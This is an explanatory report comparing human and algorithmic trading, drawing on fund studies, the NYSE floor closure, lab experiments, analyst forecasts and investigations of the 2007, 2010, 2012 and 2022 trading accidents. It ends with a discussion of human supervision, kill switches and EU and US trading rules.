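Funds run by people and funds run by coded rules have competed in real markets for decades, so investors can compare them without a simulated market. If programs fail mainly where goals are hard to specify, people should do better at those parts of trading. But a comparison needs a score, and researchers use returns, prices or forecast errors, which are all easy to measure. A person may win on such a score because they have information the program lacks or react better to other traders, rather than because they understand what an owner wants.

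### Hedge funds run by rules and by people

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compares systematic hedge funds, whose daily trades follow coded rules, with discretionary funds, whose trades are decided by people. It uses monthly returns after fees from June 1996 to December 2014. The database contains 2,182 macro funds, which bet on broad markets such as currencies, bonds and share indices, and 6,955 equity funds, which buy some shares and sell others short. The main comparison excludes the smallest funds.

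The database didn't identify which equity funds were systematic, so a program classified a fund as systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm", "computer", "model" or "statistical", and as discretionary otherwise. LeCompte, in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*, warns that this may not separate the two kinds accurately. A stock picker who mentions a "risk model" would be classified as systematic, and mistakes like that make the groups look more alike than they are.

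Harvey and colleagues then removed the part of each group's return that an investor could have earned from eight simple strategies, or factors, that were already well known in 1996:

alpha = average return above cash − sum of (exposure to each factor × that factor's average return)

Three of the factors are shares, government bonds and corporate credit. Four are trading styles, such as buying recent winners or holding currencies with high interest rates. The last is a strategy of buying options that pay out when share prices move sharply in either direction. It loses money on average, as insurance does, so a fund that behaves like a buyer of such options gets credit for the protection. For systematic macro funds, the sum is

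5.01% − 2.01% (bonds) + 3.21% (option buying) − 1.36% (everything else) = 4.85%

| Annual figures | Systematic macro | Discretionary macro | Systematic equity | Discretionary equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return above cash | 5.01% | 2.86% | 2.88% | 4.09% |
| Alpha | 4.85% | 1.57% | 1.11% | 1.22% |
| Volatility after adjustment | 10.9% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Alpha ÷ volatility | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

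The systematic macro funds had much higher alpha, but they took about twice the risk, and the difference in alpha has a t-statistic of only 1.66. Among equity funds there is practically no difference. Much of the systematic macro funds' alpha may also come from simple trend following. Harvey and colleagues left trend following out of their factors because researchers documented it only later, and they accept that a study starting today would probably include it.

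Rattray and Van Hemert worked for Man Group, whose AHL division runs systematic funds. Sinclair had recently left the firm, and Harvey advised it. They all had some interest in showing that investors are wrong to avoid systematic funds. However, they claim only that the aversion may be unjustified, and they say that these funds are not intrinsically superior.

The choice of manager mattered more than the choice between people and rules. Within each group, a fund at the 75th percentile had an alpha between 5.9 and 10.5 percentage points higher than a fund at the 25th. These results don't measure judgement about goals, because both groups are evaluated by the same score and people still choose what the rules are for in a systematic fund. The groups differ in who makes the daily decisions, so the comparison mixes skill, private information and the choice of markets.

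### Funds missing from the records

Suppose ten funds start together. Eight earn 6% in a year, and two lose 30% and close. The true average is

(8 × 6% − 2 × 30%) ÷ 10 = −1.2%

but a database that keeps only surviving funds shows 6%. A similar problem arises when a firm starts several small funds, waits three years, and adds only the best one to a database along with its history. Harvey and colleagues kept the dead funds and deleted returns from before each fund joined. Their figures for individual managers, however, cover only funds with at least 36 months of data, which leaves out those that failed quickly.

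These errors distort a comparison only if they affect one group more than the other, which is possible because a firm can easily create variants of a coded strategy and promote the luckiest. A harder problem is that managers choose their own approach. People who write rules presumably choose markets where rules work, such as heavily traded futures, while a stock picker may look for obscure companies. Equal results could mean that each method suits the markets where it is used, in which case swapping the methods would worsen both results.

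### Recessions and AI-run funds

Results may also depend on the economy. The CFA Institute describes a study by Simona Abis of American equity mutual funds from 2000 to 2017. Quantitative funds did better than discretionary ones outside recessions, and worse during them. This is what the data explanation predicts, because past data contain few recessions to learn from. But the evidence is weak, since the United States had only two recessions in those years. The difference could also reflect a change of goal, if discretionary managers became more cautious when their clients did, and we can't tell from fund returns whether that or better forecasting was the cause.

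Studies of AI-run funds are newer and mostly smaller. Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren found that AI-powered mutual funds did not beat the market but significantly outperformed human-managed funds, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do AI-powered mutual funds outperform the market?* (2021). They attributed the difference to lower trading costs, better stock picking and weaker behavioural biases. Alpha Architect (2024) notes that the sample covered 15 AI funds over 26 months, which is far too short a period to separate skill from luck in most funds.

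In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) identified AI hedge funds from regulatory filings, labour-market data and descriptions of strategies. These funds beat other hedge funds in the early years, but the advantage shrank over time, even among the first to adopt AI. Competition would produce that pattern whether or not the programs' goals were well specified. The returns of AI funds also moved together less than those of other hedge funds, which is some reassurance about AI herding, at least with the systems in use so far.

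Ed deHaan and colleagues found a much larger gap in a retrospective experiment. Their "AI analyst" used public information to readjust the portfolios of over 3,300 mutual funds every three months from 1990 to 2020. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the human managers had produced $2.8 million of alpha a quarter. The adjusted portfolios earned $17.1 million a quarter more, and 93% of them beat the originals, according to Fortune (2025).

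DeHaan's team spent a year looking for a mistake and found none. Still, nobody in 1990 had this software, and if many funds had used it, their trades would have moved prices and removed some of the profit. The experiment shows that managers left public information unused. It also has the program correct the person, when usually the person overrides the program.

People may still be useful for restraining a program. SMU's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025), a university article about research on mutual funds, warns that following machine-learning signals without human intervention can lead to constant trading and prohibitive costs. It concludes that the most successful funds combine AI with human expertise. But a program would also trade less if its objective included trading costs, so the people in those funds may partly be making up for a fixable omission.

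### A trading floor closes

Fund managers choose how to invest, but the COVID-19 pandemic forced human traders off the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which moved to fully electronic trading on 23 March 2020. Its market makers, the firms responsible for orderly trading in particular shares, continued to work remotely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020), floor brokers, who handle orders for clients, could not execute trades during the closure.

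Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared shares listed on the NYSE, which lost their floor traders, with similar shares on Nasdaq, which never had any. The calculation subtracts one change from the other. If the gap between buying and selling prices had widened from 10 cents to 16 on the NYSE and from 10 cents to 15 on Nasdaq, the estimated effect of the closure would be

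(16 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 1 cent

Spreads widened on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq. Pricing errors, which are temporary departures of a share's price from its value, grew by 2% to 6%, according to University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). That increase is modest, since a 10-cent error would become at most 10.6 cents, but most orders at the exchange were already electronic before the closure.

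The floor reopened in stages, with a limited number of brokers returning under distancing rules on 26 May and market makers following in mid-June. Brogaard and colleagues examined two partial reopenings with different characteristics to find out why the floor mattered. They concluded that meeting in person helps people pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. For example, a broker might learn in conversation that someone else has a large block of shares to sell. On this account, the floor's advantage comes from private information, which fits the theory that well-informed people can beat AI traders.

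Roesch's second reason, given in the University at Buffalo release, is that clients can allow a broker some latitude. A client can say "buy patiently unless the market turns" and leave the broker to decide what counts as turning. Of the advantages in these comparisons, this is the closest to judgement about a goal that nobody has fully written down. Spreads and pricing errors can't show how much it contributed. Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* adds that in a 2020 draft the effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, which the researchers considered the least routine part of the day. But auctions also bring together many large orders, so information would matter most there too.

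#### The week everything changed

The NYSE floor closed during a market crash. Comparing the two exchanges removes any shock that hit both equally, but not one that hit NYSE companies harder. The timing could also bias a simple before-and-after comparison the other way, towards finding that removing the brokers helped. Nasdaq's own figures, published by Markets Media, show that trading became easier and volatility before the close fell for all shares in the week of the closure. The reopenings are useful because they came later, in calmer conditions, though the pandemic was still changing from week to week.

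*Vestigial Tails?* draws the opposite conclusion about the last minutes of the day. NYSE floor brokers can send orders to the closing auction after the deadline for everyone else. According to an earlier version of the paper, most investors couldn't see these orders until five minutes after their own deadline. The version published in *Management Science* finds that price changes in the closing auction are more likely to reverse on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, which suggests that the auction pushed prices too far. The paper attributes this to larger last-minute imbalances, and evidence from the floor's closure in 2020 supports that explanation.

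The two papers use different measures, so the findings of both may be correct. The second is a reason not to treat everything brokers do as judgement, since a late deadline is a privilege that an exchange could grant to a program.

The NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) gives evidence in favour of human traders. Market makers worked remotely for about four weeks from late December 2020. After they returned to the floor, the prices set in auctions that restart trading after a halt were closer to the prices of the next two minutes. The NYSE sells access to its floor, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The comparison also has no control group, and market volume and volatility rose when the market makers returned, so the improvement may have had other causes.

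### Students in charge of robots

An experiment can avoid such problems by giving everyone the same market. In *Humans in charge of trading robots* (2024), Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues ran 17 trading sessions with 137 participants at two Australian universities. Participants traded a stock that lasted 15 periods and paid a random dividend, averaging 50 cents, at the end of each. Its value therefore started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents a period. Everyone knew this, but people in such markets regularly bid the price far above the value before it crashes.

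In 13 sessions, participants could launch simple robots while continuing to trade by hand. One type kept an offer open to buy or sell at a price the participant had chosen. The other traded only when somebody else offered a good enough price. The researchers expected robots to reduce mispricing, because choosing one forces a person to think ahead, and expected the strongest effect where participants couldn't stop a robot once it was running.

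| Rules of the session | Sessions | Average gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|
| Trading by hand only | 4 | 179 cents |
| Robots optional, can be stopped | 7 | 172 cents |
| Robots optional, can't be stopped | 3 | 209 cents |
| Robots can't be stopped, penalty for not using one | 3 | 161 cents |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With only three to seven sessions per group, the experiment could detect only a large effect, but the results show no sign of the improvement that the researchers expected. The robots traded at prices that people had chosen, so they could also trade at bubble prices if people chose them.

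Spreads were wider with robots until about the tenth period. Sudden jumps and crashes were common in the first period of the robot sessions. In one session, participants launched 35 robots in that period and quickly stopped and replaced many of them as they tried to guess what others would do. But once the researchers controlled for the period, only the sessions with a penalty had significantly more jumps and crashes than the manual sessions. Trades that involved an order placed by hand were less likely to be part of a crash, though small manual orders that triggered a trade made upward jumps more likely.

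Using robots was not in itself associated with higher earnings. When the researchers accounted for several measures of robot use at once, participants who launched more robots earned more, and those who left a larger share of their trading to robots earned less. The people who did best therefore combined robots with manual trading. The paper gives the effects in cents, but its standard errors are plausible only if the unit is the experimental dollar. In that case, a robot share 50 percentage points higher was associated with earning $72 less. Average earnings were $248.

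Participants chose how to mix manual and automated trading, so the result doesn't prove that mixing raises earnings. Asparouhova and colleagues acknowledge that people who know when to use a robot may just be better traders. Total earnings in a session were also fixed, apart from random variation in dividends, so the winners' gains came from other participants. The goal was precisely defined, and nobody had private information about the stock. If people contributed anything here, it was the ability to anticipate other traders and the freedom to change course.

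### One trader replaced by an algorithm

Algorithms did improve prices in a related experiment. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, announced news about an asset's value during trading and had either a person or one of two algorithms act as a large trader. The first algorithm posted offers for others to accept, like a market maker, and the second accepted other people's offers. If news raised the asset's value from $50 to $60 while someone was still offering to sell at $50, the second algorithm bought before the seller could react and gained $10 at the seller's expense.

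Some traders valued the asset more than others, so trade could make people better off overall. If an owner values it at $10 and a buyer at $14, a sale creates $4 of benefit, whatever the price. Corgnet and colleagues measured how much of the possible benefit each market achieved:

| Large trader | Share of possible benefit | Effect on the average human trader |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 35% | – |
| Algorithm that posts offers | 60% | No change |
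| Algorithm that accepts offers | 43% (not significantly higher) | Lower profits |

Both algorithms brought prices closer to the asset's true value and reduced volatility. The algorithm that posted offers kept nearly all of the extra benefit for itself. The algorithm that accepted offers earned 49% more than the one that posted them, so a firm that cares only about profit would choose it even though it does less for the market. Corgnet and colleagues could see this conflict between the firm's goal and everyone else's only because they measured benefit directly, as both algorithms looked helpful when judged by prices alone.

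The contrast with the student robots probably arose because researchers designed these algorithms to respond to public news, whereas the students had to pick the prices at which their robots would trade. People had no hidden knowledge to contribute in either experiment, and the program's speed decided the result where the correct response to news was clear. The algorithms also narrowed the earnings gap between traders with high scores on a reasoning test and the others. The high scorers' median earnings were 15% higher when all traders were human, but only 6% higher when an algorithm was present.

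### Analysts, a machine and the two combined

The largest test of combining people with machines covers forecasts rather than trades. Stock analysts publish target prices, usually for 12 months ahead. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built a program to make the same forecasts from company accounts, official filings, and industry and economic data. For each forecast, they trained the program on earlier years and gave it only information available before the analyst's forecast. A 2022 draft by Cao and colleagues used 948,054 forecasts by 11,341 analysts.

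Maryland Smith's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024) reports that, in the published version of the study, the machine came closer than analysts to the actual price in 54.5% of cases from 2001 to 2018. The researchers kept improving the program until they were confident it could beat the analysts, so this result is less informative than it seems. In a 2021 version by Cao and colleagues, which forecast year-end prices, analysts with a consistently good record over the previous five years were about even with the machine.

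Analysts may not have been trying only to be accurate. Their forecasts in the 2021 version were typically 5.2% too high, and optimism can help an analyst keep on good terms with a company's managers. The score therefore left out part of what the analysts wanted. When the researchers used machine learning to correct predictable biases, the analysts' share of wins rose from 45.5% to 46.5%, so bias accounted for

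(46.5 − 45.5) ÷ (50 − 45.5) = 22%

of their shortfall. The same calculation gave 69% in the 2022 draft, so nobody should rely much on either figure.

Analysts predicted prices better than the machine for companies in financial distress and for those whose value lay in research, staff or other intangible assets. The 2022 draft also lists small companies whose shares rarely trade among those where analysts did better. The machine did better when there was a lot of public information to process. This pattern is consistent with analysts knowing things that were missing from the program's data and being more familiar with situations that were rare in it. The target was always an exact future price, so the analysts were not interpreting anyone's goal.

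#### Why a worse forecast can help

Cao and colleagues then gave the machine the analysts' forecasts as an extra input. In the 2022 draft, the combined model beat the machine alone in 55.8% of cases. According to Maryland Smith, the combined model in the published version avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the machine's.

A person's forecast can improve a machine's even if it is less accurate. Suppose the machine's errors have a standard deviation of $10 and the analyst's $12, and the two are unrelated. The error of their simple average has a standard deviation of

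½ × √(10² + 12²) ≈ $7.80

because the mistakes often cancel out. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about $9.50, which is still slightly better than the machine alone. Combining helps most when the person knows different things, and it stops helping if both make the same mistakes.

This is good evidence for collecting people's opinions, but not for letting people veto trades. In the combined model, the program weights the analysts' views using years of their past forecasts. A veto helps only if the person cancels trades that the model would get wrong more than half the time. An opinion can be valuable as an input without meeting that standard.

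Cao and colleagues also looked at analysts who probably had machines to help them. Data firms had begun selling new kinds of company information that take machine learning to process, such as satellite pictures of shops' car parks. After such data became available for a company, the analysts who covered it improved relative to the machine, which didn't have the new data. The gains were concentrated at brokers that had hired people with AI skills. This comes closer to people and programs working together in practice, but the analysts also gained a new source of information, so the improvement may owe as much to the new data as to the machines' help.

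## What people did when automated trading went wrong

Average returns and forecast errors reveal little about emergencies, when a person may have only minutes to stop a program. Regulators and researchers have reconstructed four such emergencies in detail, from 2007, 2010, 2012 and 2022. Their causes fall into four types:

- Faulty code: the software did something nobody had asked for.
- Incomplete instruction: the software did as instructed, but the instruction left out a condition that mattered.
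- Human error: a person gave the software the wrong instruction by mistake.
- Wrong objective: the software pursued the wrong target, as the Galaxy Empire programs did when they ignored fees.

Cases of incomplete instructions or wrong objectives would support the view that objectives are the weak point, because in both the objective was badly specified.

### August 2007: many funds sell at once

Quantitative equity funds used coded rules to buy shares that looked attractive and sell short those that didn't, usually with borrowed money. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of them suffered unprecedented losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that one large fund or bank trading desk had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded money. Other funds held similar shares, so the sale caused them losses too. Khandani and Lo inferred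 this from a hedge-fund database and simulated portfolios, so the first seller's identity and motive remain unknown.

Their later versions of the paper supply most of this timeline:

- July: simulated portfolios built on common signals start losing money.
- 1 August, 10:45 to 11:30: a brief wave of selling.
- 6 August, from the opening until 13:00: a longer wave.
- 8 August: market makers start to withdraw, which leaves fewer buyers.
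- 10 August: the losing portfolios rebound sharply.

A fund manager could see the losses but not who was selling, or why. The choice was to cut positions or hold on. Suppose a fund has positions worth $600 on $100 of its investors' money, and the positions lose 5%. The investors' money falls to $70, and the remaining $570 of positions is now about eight times that amount, up from six. Returning to six times means closing positions worth $150. The investors' money then depends on the next move:

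| | Positions gain 5% | Positions lose another 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fund cuts to $420 | $91.00 | $49.00 |
| Fund holds $570 | $98.50 | $41.50 |

Funds that had kept their positions gained from the rebound on 10 August, while those that had just cut them missed part of it. In the published version, Khandani and Lo (2011) found that a simulated market-making strategy lost heavily that week but made money before and after it, so the strategy had not stopped working for good. However, they found signs of disruption until the end of the year. Nobody could have known on the Thursday that prices would recover on the Friday, and a fund whose lenders wanted their money back had to cut its positions anyway. These daily results come from simulations, which can't show how many real funds cut their positions or what it cost them.

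When a fund sold shares to reduce its own risk, it also pushed prices further against the funds that still held the same shares. Human intervention was therefore probably part of what went wrong in this case.

The closest category is incomplete instruction, because the funds' rules took too little account of how many others were making the same bets. Scarce data also contributed, because the funds couldn't see their rivals' positions and their price histories contained few weeks like this one.

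### 6 May 2010: a sale with no price limit

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is a clearer case of an incomplete instruction. A mutual fund company wanted to protect its shares against a fall, so it used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. The company told the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares, published their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects the official documents, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings at length.

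In New York time, the main events were:

- 14:32: the program starts selling in a market that is already volatile.
- 14:45: it has sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price has fallen rapidly.
- 14:45:28: buyers' waiting orders are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading.
- 14:45:33: trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover.
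- 15:08: the E-mini is back near its level before the drop.

Trading volume was a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb. Suppose one trader buys 1,000 contracts and immediately sells them to another. The volume is now 2,000, so a program selling 9% of it sells 180 contracts instead of 90, even though no additional buyer wants to keep the contracts. This was a danger on 6 May because fast traders and market makers could not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they never held more than 6,000 between them.

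#### Did the program cause the crash?

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the blame placed on the sale. It described the sale as hundreds of smaller orders placed as part of a genuine hedge. The 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. But the program sold almost half of the 75,000 in 13 minutes, as buyers were disappearing.

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* included a defence of the trades based on the E-mini's rise while the orders were being filled. This is compatible with the official account, since the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after the price had started to recover.

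Another disagreement was about the kind of orders the program used. An order that waits for a buyer puts less pressure on the price than one that sells immediately at whatever price buyers are offering. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data firm Nanex argued that all of the program's orders waited for a buyer, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half sold immediately.

Menkveld and Yueshen propose a further cause in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Traders normally buy a contract in one market when it is cheaper than its equivalent in another, so a large seller can reach buyers from both markets. They explain in INSEAD Knowledge that this link weakened just before the crash, and that the shares that first showed the problem were the first to fall. The weakened link left the seller with only the buyers in its own market. Menkveld and Yueshen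 call their evidence suggestive.

In 2015 the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader, of contributing to the crash through manipulation. Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest* reports that CME was willing to look at new information. Sarao's role is also in dispute. The program was probably an important cause, but the market was fragile before it started.

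#### Five seconds without trading

When a falling price triggers one investor's stop order, the sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME's safeguard automatically halted trading when a chain of such sales would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

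The market reopened 0.75 of a point higher and rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. CME designed the safeguard and had an interest in praising it. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, although one event isn't enough to establish what would have happened without it.

The pause did not protect individual shares. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 14:40 level. Dealers had left offers to buy or sell that they never expected anyone to accept, some at a penny.

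The seller let the program finish. By the time anyone could have understood the crash, the price was rising, so stopping the program would have prevented little harm. A price limit set beforehand would have been more useful, such as an instruction to wait whenever the price had fallen by 2% in five minutes. More market data would not have corrected the program's instruction, because the program wasn't designed to learn from it.

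### 1 August 2012: Knight's forgotten code

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of American share trading. It used a program to divide customers' orders into smaller pieces and send them to exchanges, stopping when each customer had the right number of shares. On 1 August 2012, part of that program failed to stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the history, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied:

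1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested whether the old function still worked.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked.

Orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg. Because it had no working counter, it would fill an order to buy 100 shares and then keep buying.

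From about 8:01, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The fault was still there when the market opened at 9:30.

Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which source a position had come from.

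Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Suspecting the new code was understandable, since it was the latest change, but removing it activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

The orders stopped after about 45 minutes. The program had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the program ran. The share prices of 37 companies moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in them.

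The problem at Knight was faulty code, made worse by human error in installing and repairing it. The intended instruction was clear and complete. Staff could have disconnected the program without understanding the fault, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do so. One of Knight's trading groups did have an automatic shutdown that stopped some strategies when they passed a limit on profit or loss.

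Knight had also missed a chance to learn from an earlier accident. In October 2011 one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight took steps to prevent that particular mistake but didn't examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### 2 May 2022: Citigroup's $444 billion basket

At Citigroup in London, a trader made a mistake while using a program that was working properly. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the result was an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

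The trader did check the size, but a data feed was down and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1. The box the trader looked at therefore showed

58,000,000 × −1 = −58,000,000

which was the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the warnings that traders were allowed to dismiss, and chose to override them. Another window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

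Automatic checks stopped most of the order:

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Blocked by limits the trader could not override | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic checks after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |

(The figures are rounded and don't add up exactly.)

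The checks thus removed about 94% of the basket, though some orders had partly traded before their suspension. The execution program also limited the harm by spreading the sales over many hours to match the day's average price. It had sold only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion it received, but that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A broad index of European shares excluding Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

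Several people were in a position to notice:

- The team that normally watched such orders was on leave. Its replacements didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. When the market fell, they phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why.
- A second team's software hid nearly all the relevant alerts. That team sent an e-mail at 09:31 and followed it up four hours later.
- At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk report, expecting to see a position that would gain about $1 billion for every doubling of prices, and saw one of $800 million in the opposite direction. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

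Citigroup lost $48 million. The cancellation helped, but the person who made it had dismissed the warnings 14 minutes earlier. Better limits would have helped more. Since 2013, the bank's New York desk had used a limit on the value of a whole basket that traders could not override, and the FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have prevented the incident. Another check suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed it.

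The main cause was human error, and weak controls allowed it to reach the market. The execution program had a clear objective and carried it out correctly, but the order it received was wrong.

### Three accidents that stayed small

The Citigroup investigation also revealed failures in three earlier incidents at the firm that would probably never have become public otherwise. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, describes them in its *Final Notice* (2024).

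The accident most like Knight's happened at Citigroup in May 2021, when a program handling a client's order started sending about 600 duplicate orders a second. Staff had switched off a redundant check months earlier, and a software bug had also switched off the check for duplicates. The disabled check produced no alerts, so Citigroup's monitors did not detect the problem. An exchange spotted it at 14:27. The bank's technology staff obtained approval and cancelled the original order by 14:45, after the program had sent 1,066,493 duplicates. Sending that many at 600 a second takes about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for about ten minutes before the exchange noticed.

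Citigroup's staff, unlike Knight's, stopped the program before looking for the cause. This is good evidence that a person can end a malfunction without understanding it, though 18 minutes is a long time when a program trades that fast.

In November 2020 a trader noticed that a $12.5 million hedge was taking too long. After talking to a colleague, the trader found that a software update had wrongly applied price limits. The trader removed them, and the loss was minor. A warning about the limits had appeared at the start, but the trader had closed it because similar warnings appeared often.

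In the third incident, people made things worse. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move them from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders as too large, so neither would have traded if staff had done nothing. Staff split the purchase in two but didn't notice that the sale had also failed. Only the first part of the purchase, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time. With no matching sale, it pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

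### How often was the objective to blame?

| Accident | Main cause | What people's actions achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Incomplete instruction and scarce data | Cutting positions reduced each fund's risk but added to the selling |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Incomplete instruction | An automatic pause helped, and nobody stopped the program |
| Knight, 2012 | Faulty code | An attempted repair spread the fault |
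| Citigroup, 2022 | Human error | The trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes |

No program pursued the wrong objective in any of the four cases. The flash crash best supports the view that objectives are the weak point, because the seller's instruction left out the price. The events of 2007 partly support that view, and the Knight and Citigroup cases don't support it at all. The data explanation is no better supported, since scarce data played a part only in 2007. The setting that disabled the stops of Naja and colleagues' trading agents in August 2026 was another software fault.

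Knight's program once had a rule for when to stop, which relied on a counter. A change to the code disabled that rule, and writing the goal more carefully would not have repaired the counter. Neither Knight's program nor Citigroup's had a rule against trading absurd amounts, but calling their objectives incomplete for that reason would not help distinguish one cause from another, because almost any accident can be described as a missing instruction.

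Four accidents are also too few to estimate how common each cause is, and the selection favours sudden failures. Knight's losses were impossible to hide. Algorithms that learned to collude would cause no crash and lead to no official report. A fund whose forecasts are worthless because it had too little data usually just closes. Anyone judging from famous accidents will therefore probably underestimate the harm from wrong objectives and scarce data.

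Publicly known accidents are an even worse guide to how often people prevent failures. Suppose that trading programs malfunction 100 times in a year, and staff stop 95 of the malfunctions before anyone outside the firm notices. The public hears only about the five they failed to stop. If programs malfunctioned only five times and staff stopped none of them, the public would still hear about five accidents, although the staff's success rate would be zero instead of 95%.

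Needless interventions are just as hard to count. A trader who stops a program that is working properly may lose money without causing an accident that anyone would investigate. To judge human supervision fairly, researchers would need firms' internal records of every malfunction, near miss and false alarm. Some of these records exist. In January 2022, three months before the $444 billion order, the Prudential Regulation Authority told Citigroup to use its own history of incidents and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first.

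## Approval, limits and kill switches in use

A person can supervise a trading system by approving each action in advance, watching it with the power to stop it, or reviewing its actions afterwards. American and European law requires firms to combine human supervision with automatic limits. A small study from October 2026 provides a rare log of what one supervisor approved, vetoed and missed on a running system.

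### Speed decides what a person can do

Approval works only when the action can wait. A fund can wait a day for a signature on a monthly change, and a broker can hold a very large order for a minute while somebody checks it, but a market maker can't delay its quotes for approval.

Watching works at higher speeds, provided that people respond faster than the damage builds up. Before somebody stops a faulty program, it can trade roughly

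amount traded = orders per second × size of each order × (seconds until an alert + seconds until a person acts)

Suppose a program wrongly buys $10,000 of shares 50 times a second. If an alert appears after 5 seconds and a trader stops the program a minute later, it has bought $32.5 million of shares. If the trader first spends ten minutes looking for the cause, the program buys about $300 million. An automatic limit of $2 million on the total position would have blocked the program after four seconds, before the alert appeared.

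People can review trades afterwards, however fast the trading, because the records remain available. Review can't reverse a trade, so it helps most with faults that recur or cause damage over days. It also suits misconduct such as spoofing, where each order may look ordinary and only the pattern reveals the misconduct.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the main rule is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or let clients trade through them. Their controls must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that suggests a mistake, or looks like a duplicate. With narrow exceptions, the firm must control these checks so that a client can't loosen them. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed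 trades, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The SEC's market access rule doesn't require a person to approve orders. It was already in force when Knight Capital's trading program ran out of control in 2012, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for violating it.

The European Union's rules are more detailed. Its main law on securities trading, MiFID II, and a technical standard called RTS 6 require five automatic checks on orders:

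- a price collar, which blocks orders too far from the current price
- a maximum value for an order
- a maximum number of shares or contracts in an order
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat itself without a person restarting it

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how firms should apply limits to orders. Firms must have "hard blocks", which stop an order. A trader must not be able to override a hard block or get round it by splitting the order. ESMA also recommends, but does not require, "soft blocks", which have a lower threshold and warn the trader, who may continue.

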